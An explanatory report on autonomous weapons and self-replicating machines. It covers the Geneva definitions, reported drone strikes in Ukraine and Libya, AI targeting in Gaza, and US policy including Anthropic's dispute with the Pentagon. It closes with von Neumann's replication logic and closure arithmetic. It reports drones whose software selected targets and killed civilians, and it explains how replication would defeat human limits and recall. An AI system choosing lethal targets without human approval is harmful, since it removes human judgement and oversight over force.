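# Autonomous military robots and self-replicating weapons

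## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would make one self-replicating?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone has switched it on, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. A simple example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which uses radar to find and shoot down incoming missiles and entered service in 1980. A self-replicating weapon would also build working copies of itself, and each copy could build more. No self-replicating military robot exists. Diplomats and lawyers have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, while the study of self-copying machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described one in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The two subjects have separate literatures and vocabularies, and people who write about both often mix up the terms.

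### Choosing a target

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. They assigned the subject of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts, here called the expert group. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted agreed elements on 4 September 2026, including a working description of these weapons.

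The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of that December, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Roughly, to identify a target is to work out what a detected object is, and to select it is to choose that object as the one to hit. To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon that only damages equipment still counts, although the official name of the category includes the word "lethal".

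"Select" is hard to define. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal study by Aurel Sari, found no agreed list of the steps involved in selecting a target. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use only two verbs, "select" and "engage", but the ICRC once spelled out "select" to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, so its two verbs cover much the same ground as Geneva's three. The United Kingdom read "select" much more narrowly in 2018, arguing that Phalanx detects targets using parameters set by its controller and does not select them by its own reasoning. On that reading, a weapon that matches sensor data against a stored profile would not be autonomous.

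Autonomous weapons select targets by matching them against a profile. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. After its crew launches it towards a chosen area, it searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signals, and dives on any that match without further confirmation from the crew. People decide what kind of target to attack, roughly where, and when to launch, but they don't decide which radar it hits. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

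A weapon therefore still fits the description when a person sets its target type in advance, and the December 2025 draft includes a sentence to that effect. Otherwise the category would be nearly empty, since every weapon of this kind carries some human instruction about what to attack.

The expert group did leave out weapons sent against a target that people have already picked. The American HARM missile, like the Harpy, homes on radar emissions. A crew that fires a HARM at one particular air-defence radar has chosen the target, and the seeker only improves the aim. Sari points out that the distinction is slight, because if the crew widens the seeker's settings to let the missile attack any radar of a certain class within a search area, it is doing what the Harpy does.

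Groups of targets caused more disagreement, because a crew that names a "specific group of targets" may be choosing them or only describing them. In the debate at the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh wanted the wording changed to "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member. Ireland called the whole exception a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon flies and the farther it travels. The wording stayed ambiguous enough that the chair had to record how to read it. According to a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, a specific group is one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of objects from which the weapon selects its targets does not qualify,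 so the weapon remains covered.

The chair also recorded that whether a system fits the description depends on its capability, not its design purpose or main function. That is in tension with the exception, which depends on what a crew did before a particular attack. The same drone might fit the description when its crew sends it to hunt for tanks, but not when they send it to attack one tank they have been watching.

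Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, because it applies no force. The US Project Maven, for example, uses computer vision to find and classify objects in video and satellite images. People then decide what to do about those objects, though the software may heavily influence their decision.

Not every weapon that fits the description would be banned. The December 2025 draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the rules that limit how armed conflict is fought. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States disagree on what that phrase requires. Bangladesh holds that human control should extend to the specific targets, while Turkey has stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct control in every phase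 of a weapon's use.

### Making a copy

Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself, which can then make further copies. A robot arm that assembles another robot arm has replicated only if the new arm can also assemble arms. Even then, somebody has to supply the motors, the electricity and the program.

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-copying system can supply for itself. Parts that it cannot make and must import are called "vitamins". For example, a 1980 NASA summer study designed a self-copying factory for the Moon and considered shipping its computer chips from Earth. Machines can also achieve high closure as a group. A workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts of those tools, though no single tool can, and people still have to direct the work and assemble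 the pieces. A replicating production base would be an automated version of this, a set of factories and robots that together can build more such factories and robots.

Replication differs from mass production in its arithmetic. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a month has made 12,000 after one year and 24,000 after two, because the factory itself stays the same size. Now take a single robot that builds one copy of itself each month, and suppose that every copy does likewise. After a year there are 2¹², or 4,096, robots, far fewer than the drones. They overtake the drones in the fourteenth month. After two years there are 2²⁴, nearly 17 million. The general formula is

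N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t the time that has passed and T the doubling time, the time the stock takes to become twice as large. The formula holds only while materials, energy and imported parts keep pace, which on Earth they would not do for long.

The US Replicator programme, despite its name, was a plan to field drones in large numbers, which makes it mass production.

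Proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states or armed groups, by sale, theft, imitation or home production. The theft of even one drone counts because the weapon gains a new owner, but a government that builds a million drones for its own army is not proliferating them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups may acquire and modify autonomous weapons that target people, and may use them for crime or terrorism, all of which could happen even if the weapons cannot copy themselves.

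Self-propagation is the spread of a program from computer to computer by its own action. It copies only information, so a program that spreads through a fleet of 1,000 drones gains control of them without building any new ones.

### Seven cases and two questions

| System | Does it choose its own targets? | Does it make its own copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Disputed | No |
| Remotely piloted drone | No, the pilot does | No |
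| Drone that finds its own target | Yes, within a class that people set | No |
| Automated drone factory | No | No, it makes drones and not factories |
| Computer worm | Usually not | Yes, on computers that already exist |
| Engineered pathogen | No, it infects any host it can | Yes, inside the host |
| Imagined armed robot that builds more of its kind | Yes | Yes |

The landmine is the oldest doubtful case. The CCW's protocol on mines defines a mine as a munition that explodes at the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. Sari argues that a mine selects nothing, since it applies no criteria and compares no candidates. Many delegations in Geneva also exclude mines, partly because the protocol already regulates them. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among the most common autonomous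 weapons. If "choose" means to weigh one object against another, Sari has the stronger argument. But the soldier who lays a mine knows no more about its victim than a Harpy crew knows about the radar it attacks, and probably less. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same words that define a mine.

The table should list a remotely piloted drone that leaves every decision to its pilot as neither autonomous nor self-replicating. Whether the drone is autonomous becomes doubtful when the manufacturer adds software that can find targets after the radio link fails. It is still not autonomous if the software only homes in on a vehicle the pilot had already marked, but it is if the software searches for another vehicle of the same type.

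An automated drone factory is an example of mass production, not self-replication, even though its robots build more robots. The drones it produces cannot make anything, and the plant does not grow. It would begin to qualify as self-replicating if its robots could also make the plant's own machines and construct a second building. That change could happen gradually, with no clear point at which the factory became a replicating production base.

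A computer worm is a program that spreads over networks on its own. It copies itself in the full sense, since each copy can make more. Most worms enter any machine open to them, but some could check what kind of machine they have reached before doing damage, much as the Harpy compares a signal with its library. Whether such a worm is a weapon depends on the definition. Most military manuals tie the word to killing, injury or physical damage, while Australia's legal guidance also covers intangible devices and the neutralisation of objects.

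Pathogens fall just outside the dangerous corner of the table. A virus discriminates only in the sense that it can enter some cells and not others, which makes it more like a mine than a Harpy. Low closure restrains a self-copying system only when what it lacks is hard to obtain. A virus has very low closure because it relies on the machinery of the cell it infects to reproduce, but this hardly slows it, because hosts are plentiful.

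A robot is a self-replicating autonomous weapon only if it carries weapons, attacks targets that nobody has individually picked, and produces copies that do the same. An unarmed robot that builds more robots is an industrial machine.

### Three routes to a weapon that multiplies

One worry concerns small machines that copy themselves using material from their surroundings. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in the 1980s with *Engines of Creation*, a book on nanotechnology that imagined devices assembling things, including other such devices, molecule by molecule. Because no one would be supplying these machines, they would need either almost complete closure or surroundings that provided most of what they needed, as a living cell does for a virus.

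Factories that build factories would need much less than a machine that copies itself. Chips could come from abroad, and people could keep doing the jobs that are hard to automate while robots took over the others one at a time. The stock of weapons could still double on a regular schedule, even though no single machine copied itself. The danger would then depend less on a runaway machine than on who owns the factories and how much faster they grow than a rival's.

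Self-spreading software is the only route to a self-replicating weapon where the copying already works. It needs no ore or assembly line, and it can spread as fast as a network allows. But it could cause physical harm only through machines that someone else has built and connected, so the number of those machines limits that harm.

### Why the combination is worse

People no longer decide each attack an autonomous weapon makes, but if the weapon cannot replicate, they still decide how many exist. The limits states would set under the December 2025 draft, on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, rely on this. If a commander launches 50 drones and allows each of them ten attacks, the maximum is 500 attacks, and a legal adviser can weigh that figure beforehand. If the drones can build others, the maximum becomes ten times however many drones eventually exist,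 a number that nobody has chosen and that the adviser cannot weigh beforehand.

Robots that can replicate but fire only on a human order may become more numerous than anyone planned, but they are still only a very large arsenal. If they can also fire without an order, humans no longer decide how many robots there are or when they fire.

Self-replication would weaken other safeguards too. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers what the system does "once activated", which assumes that a person activates it, but a copy would be activated by its parent machine. The draft also calls for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in good time, or for the weapon to disable itself. A recall signal would have to reach every descendant, including any built since the last count, and a self-destruct timer would help only if each machine passed it on intact. Any error in the stored target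 profile would also pass to the copies.

How much control people keep over the number of self-replicating weapons depends on closure, the degree to which the weapons can copy themselves without outside supplies. A robot that needs one imported chip for every copy stops multiplying when the shipments stop, so whoever controls the shipments still decides how many weapons there will be, even though the robots' attacks are just as autonomous.

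## How autonomous are the weapons in use now, and how far have they spread?

Armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. In *Army of None* (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such defences. Several states also bought the Harpy, an Israeli munition that finds and attacks radars. During the war in Ukraine, both armies began fitting target-recognition software to small, cheap drones and sending them against vehicles, buildings and soldiers. A pilot still chooses the target for most of these drones. In a few strikes, nearly all of them in Ukraine, the drone itself appears to have chosen the target, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these strikes than for others.

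### Finishing an attack without the pilot

Jamming is the main reason armies add autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine broadcast so much radio noise along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The radio link tends to be weakest in the last seconds, when the drone drops low, hills or buildings block the signal, and any jammer protecting the target is close by. Soldiers who use software that takes over at that point call it last-mile autonomy.

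In an attack of this kind, a pilot steers by video from the drone's camera and marks a tank on the screen when one appears. The drone's computer stores that patch of the image, finds it again in each new frame, and measures how far it has drifted from the point the drone is flying towards. The flight controller then turns the drone to cancel the drift. None of this needs a radio link, so the drone keeps correcting its course after it loses contact with the pilot. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes such a strike from November 2025, in which a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and still hit what was probably a Russian tank.

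That drone was not an autonomous weapon, because the operator had chosen the tank. It would become one if its software searched for another tank after smoke hid the first or the drone lost its lock. The camera, computer and airframe could stay the same.

Guidance that steers a drone onto its target in the last stage of flight spread quickly in Ukraine. In late 2024, Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that the country was using dozens of domestically made systems, but on only a small proportion of its drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an assessment from mid-2025, found that drones with machine vision could home in on a target but could not yet tell targets apart on their own. The Hindustan Times reports that by September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was announcing a tenfold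 rise since January in successful AI-guided strikes. In a test the ministry gave its suppliers that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said a human decides whether to use the technology.

A tenfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting figure, and according to Salon, drones with such functions are a small percentage of the millions that the two sides have sent into battle. Armies also have alternatives to autonomy. Russia adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and later networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. But an autonomous drone needs no cable and sends out no signal that could reveal its operator's location, so armies have a reason to want it even where those alternatives work.

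### Strikes in which the drone may have chosen

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators launched about six small fixed-wing Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The software was meant to find the final target on arrival, most likely propane tanks. One drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

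Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the New York Times's investigation of the attack. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and the group sent out no radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers made for robotics. The modules were not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain pictures the drones used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object their makers had trained them to attack. Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

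Whether the drone fits the Geneva description depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the petrol station, people chose it and the software only chose where to hit it, so Salon treats the strike as a less complete form of autonomous targeting. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it. Knowing whether the drone would have attacked a similar tank a kilometre short of the station could settle the question, but only someone with its code could find out. On either reading, the software did not choose the people who died, who were killed because the drone flew into a wall with no pilot who could have seen the building coming.

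Another Russian drone, the V2U, seems to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* traces its combat use to February 2025 and reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency found a Jetson Orin computer inside one that June. Salon adds that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need. The missing equipment proves that nobody steered the drone at the end, but not that it chose its own target, because it could have flown to coordinates entered before launch, as many long-range attack drones do. A computer able to recognise objects is stronger evidence that the drone chose its target, and code listing what to attack is the strongest.

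The drones Russia used to attack Kyiv on 2 December 2026 had an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a weekly digest. This could mean that they found and selected targets without an operator, as some Russian designs can, or only that they navigated without satellite signals.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a trial two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, gives the most detail. Ten quadcopters flew to an area that people had chosen, switched to what their makers called Terminator mode, and attacked whatever their software found. The crew had no link to the drones and received no video from them. Pilots later sent ordinary drones over the area and saw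 dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck.

If the account is right, those may be the first soldiers known to have been killed by fully autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* also makes clear that the account rests on one developer's word and an inspection after the event. The area was heavily contested, so something else could have caused the deaths and wrecked the truck. Kyiv has not officially confirmed the trial, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially denies fielding such weapons.

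The evidence for later tests is stronger. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the regiment's drones can lock on and steer themselves over the last metres, but that it uses none that select and attack targets without an operator. According to 24 Kanal, Ukrainian rules still require a person to make the final decision.

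A longer-range Ukrainian drone called the Hornet is the hardest case to reconcile with those rules. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence firm Janes, told the BBC in May 2026 that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them on to Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). It is unclear from his description whether an operator approves each attack over a long-distance link. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon in regular use and by far the largest example in this war.

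In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, said activists believed that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed. The Russian cases and the Ukrainian tests fit that view. The Hornet is the main reason to think deployment may be wider.

### Libya, the Middle East and Sudan

Before the war in Ukraine, the usual example of autonomous weapons in use was Libya. In 2020, forces of the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo for the UN Security Council reported in March 2021 that drones and loitering munitions had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. It named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a quadcopter that carries a small warhead. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

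That statement describes what the Kargu-2 could do. The panel did not identify a strike in which one had chosen its victim, and it gave no death toll. The manufacturer, STM, has said that the drone does not attack unless an operator tells it to. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* calls Libya the first potential use of a fully autonomous modern weapon, but adds that it is hard to prove that no human was involved. The Libyan evidence is weaker than the evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where investigators could read the drone's software.

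In Gaza, AI has reportedly been used to suggest targets before any weapon is launched. The magazine *+972* and the *Guardian* described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, that generate and rank possible targets. Lavender's targets are people. An officer then approves or rejects each suggestion, and a pilot or another crew carries out the strike. The accounts come mainly from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

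On either account, these systems are not autonomous weapons, because they apply no force. Officers approve the targets, but some told *+972* that they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before doing so. An officer who approves a name that quickly has formally chosen the target but has hardly examined it. Small Wars Journal describes a broadly similar American practice in the 2026 war with Iran, in which AI assisted with targeting and people kept the final decision to attack.

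Sudan's war shows how far long-range drones have spread. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that has fought the army since April 2023, has attack drones, and the army blamed it for days of drone strikes on Port Sudan in May 2025. Such drones mostly fly to coordinates entered beforehand, while the larger armed aircraft on both sides have pilots who aim through a camera. Investigators have identified models from wreckage and satellite pictures, which helps establish who supplied them. There is no public evidence that software chose the target of any strike in Sudan.

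### From Replicator to Project Agincourt

The American attempt to field cheap autonomous systems in quantity began on 28 August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that the Replicator programme would put "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands" into service within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough to risk losing. The Australian defence analyst Peter Layton explained the reasoning days later: China could bring far more ships and aircraft to a war over Taiwan than the United States could, and large numbers of cheap machines could make up the difference. Hicks wanted the programme to replicate a fast way of buying weapons.

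Replicator missed its August 2025 deadline, and press reports at the time put deliveries in the hundreds. One of the weapons chosen was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a screen, so a good part of what Replicator bought was not autonomous in the sense used in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that the Pentagon had moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, after technical and purchasing problems.

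In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a single manager for all the Defense Department's unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026), *Under new management*. On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, which National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes as a path to a full Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines, including a plan by early January for naming a commander (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about the command in the House of Representatives.

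The most advanced American programme is for jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force ordered two uncrewed jets into production in June 2026 and wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at close to $30 million each. It calls the first two aircraft it received semi-autonomous. In an October trial, an F-22 pilot gave one of the jets general instructions, which its software carried out.

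### What American policy allows

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden mass attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

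"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the policy around the directive is changing. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported on the document, which Bloomberg had obtained. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. When asked about the text, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

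On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" as one aim of the update. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a hurried rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the known policy.

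KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The 2021 principles are also separate from Directive 3000.09.

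### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow military use of their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts how the definitions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons became part of the argument. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include them.

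Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but that the weapons might one day prove necessary for defence. The government held that a supplier should not be able to restrict what the armed forces lawfully do. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages or bars its use in defence work. The June memorandum took the same position as the government, calling for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets it as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit the government's use of their products.

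In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported the request for a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

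The outcome matters for who sets limits on military AI but has little bearing on drones like the one at Zaporizhzhia. Anthropic's models are general-purpose systems that need data-centre hardware, whereas the Russian drone needed only a classifier, a small program trained to recognise a few kinds of object. Anyone with a suitable set of pictures can train one without asking an AI company.

### Must these weapons reach armed groups?

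In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. Its signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be almost inevitable, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. It would then be only a matter of time before they appeared on the black market and reached terrorists and warlords. The targeting part is software, which is easy to copy, and this strengthens the argument.

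The letter's claims about arms racing have held up fairly well. Russia and Ukraine both test drones that choose targets, and the United States is building a command for autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. Nobody can say whether this would have happened without a first mover, because the war in Ukraine gave both sides their own pressing reason to develop these weapons.

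The claim about materials is right in the sense the signatories meant, since no part of a Molniya is as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. But the drone does need an advanced chip that Russia cannot easily make, and it in effect relies on an imported module, Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Efforts to control the supply have not worked. Nvidia says that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track them after sale, and used ones are easy to find. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that a module found in a Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, well after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. It also cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China.

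The parts that add autonomy to a drone can be cheap. Jetson Orin computing modules start at $249. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module from $150 that adds target lock to other makers' drones. The module keeps a lock on a target but does not search for one. By the company's own figures, it multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the drone's cost, which implies a drone costing roughly $750 to $1,500. Low unit costs do not guarantee large numbers, however. The US Replicator program missed its target of a few thousand systems, even though the country is rich and has plenty of suppliers.

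The strongest new evidence is for the premise that this software can be copied. The software on the Zaporizhzhia drones was not locked, so investigators could read it, as could anyone else who recovered an unexploded drone. Good training data are harder to get. The Hornet's developers used thousands of hours of combat footage, but anyone who obtains the finished program does not need the footage. Export rules do little to stop the software from spreading. The Missile Technology Control Regime, with 35 member governments, concentrates on large missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42, covers conventional arms and sensitive civilian goods. According to the Hindustan Times, neither covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

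The evidence that autonomous weapons have spread is weakest for armed groups. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and the Houthis in Yemen have attacked ships and cities with long-range drones of Iranian design. In the well-known cases, a pilot aimed the drone or it flew to fixed coordinates. The closest thing to an exception is an Iranian anti-aircraft missile called the 358, which the US Navy seized on its way to the Houthis in 2019 and 2020. It circles slowly over an area and uses infrared sensors to find an aircraft to attack. If no operator picks the aircraft, an armed group has had an autonomous weapon for years, though one for use against aircraft and not people.

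Lack of need may explain the delay better than lack of supply. Last-stage guidance is worth adding where jamming is heavy, and a group that attacks a village or a poorly defended base can usually fly a drone by hand. A group facing an army with good jammers has the same reason as Russia and Ukraine to add the software, and the parts are already on sale. The letter's claim that it was a "matter of time" is therefore plausible, but it gave no date, and in the eleven years since, there has been no confirmed case of an armed group using a drone that picks out people by itself.

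## How can a machine copy itself, and how close have engineers come?

Factories build every drone in use today, and no drone takes part in making another. A machine that copied itself would need a plan of itself, a way to carry it out, and a supply of materials and energy. John von Neumann worked out this logic in the late 1940s. Engineers have since built small robots that assemble copies of themselves, but only from modules that people made beforehand, and no machine has yet copied itself from raw materials.

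### Von Neumann's scheme

One serious objection from sceptics was that a machine would need an endless description of itself to build a copy. The description is part of the machine, so a complete one would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, sets out this objection and another, that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. Cars, for example, cannot build the assembly line that makes them.

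Von Neumann divided the machine into four parts. A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds what it describes. A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it, much as a photocopier handles a page in a language its owner can't read. A controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order. The fourth part is a tape that holds the description of A, B and C. Copying then takes three steps:

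1. C starts A, which reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. C starts B, which makes a second tape from the first.
3. C puts the second tape into the new machine and switches it on.

If φ(X) stands for the tape that describes a machine X, the whole process is

A + B + C + φ(A+B+C) → 2 × [A + B + C + φ(A+B+C)]

The tape describes A, B and C but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier, B, makes the new machine's tape. The parent uses its tape twice, first as instructions that the constructor, A, interprets and then as data that B copies mark by mark. The endless regress would arise only if A had to build the tape as well.

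Living cells work the same way. They read their genes to make proteins and copy their DNA letter by letter, regardless of what it encodes. Von Neumann arrived at the principle before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

The scheme also answers the objection that a machine's offspring must be simpler than itself. The tape can describe a further device, D, such as a drill or a gun, that plays no part in copying. The constructor builds D along with everything else, and every descendant inherits it. If an error changes the description of D, the machines go on copying themselves with the altered D, which may be more complex than the original. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually stop the copying.

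Von Neumann pictured a physical machine of this kind in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on its tape, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right parts together. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites the mathematician John Kemeny's estimate that the body would need at least 32,000 parts and the tape 150,000 bits.

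For a rigorous proof, von Neumann used an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, where a pattern of squares can build a copy of itself. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first complete version, on a slightly modified grid, in 1995. Its tape has 23 times as many squares as its body, and one copy takes about 63 billion steps. William Stevens later designed a self-copying machine for a simulated world in which parts can move and connect but can't be created from nothing. It has 59,504 parts, of which 49,152 are memory.

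A chip worth a few cents can now hold Kemeny's 150,000 bits, which come to less than 19 kilobytes. But a machine that relies on such a chip needs another one for every copy of itself, and chips are among the hardest things to make.

### Closure, and the last few percent

Von Neumann's machine found its parts ready-made, and he knew how much that assumption could hide. The NASA team gave an extreme example, a robot that is complete except for one fuse. It could "reproduce" by plugging a fuse into another robot just like itself. Closure shows how much of the work a copying system really does, and it has several sides:

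- **Matter:** can the system obtain and process every material it contains?
- **Parts:** can it make every component, in sufficient numbers and fast enough, and put them together?
- **Energy:** can it generate enough power, in the right form, to do all this?
- **Information:** can it direct the work without outside instructions?

A system may have high parts closure for its product but low parts closure for itself. In the early twentieth century, Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars, so it had nearly complete parts closure for cars. It had much less for itself because it did not make car plants.

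When engineers give closure as a single percentage, they usually mean a share of mass. Suppose a fleet builds 1,000 copies of a 10-kilogram robot, 10,000 kilograms in all. If N is the number of copies, m the mass of each and c the closure, then

imported mass = N × m × (1 − c)

At 90% closure, the fleet must import 1,000 kilograms (one kilogram per robot), which a van could carry. At 99%, it must import 100 kilograms (100 grams per robot), which a car could carry.

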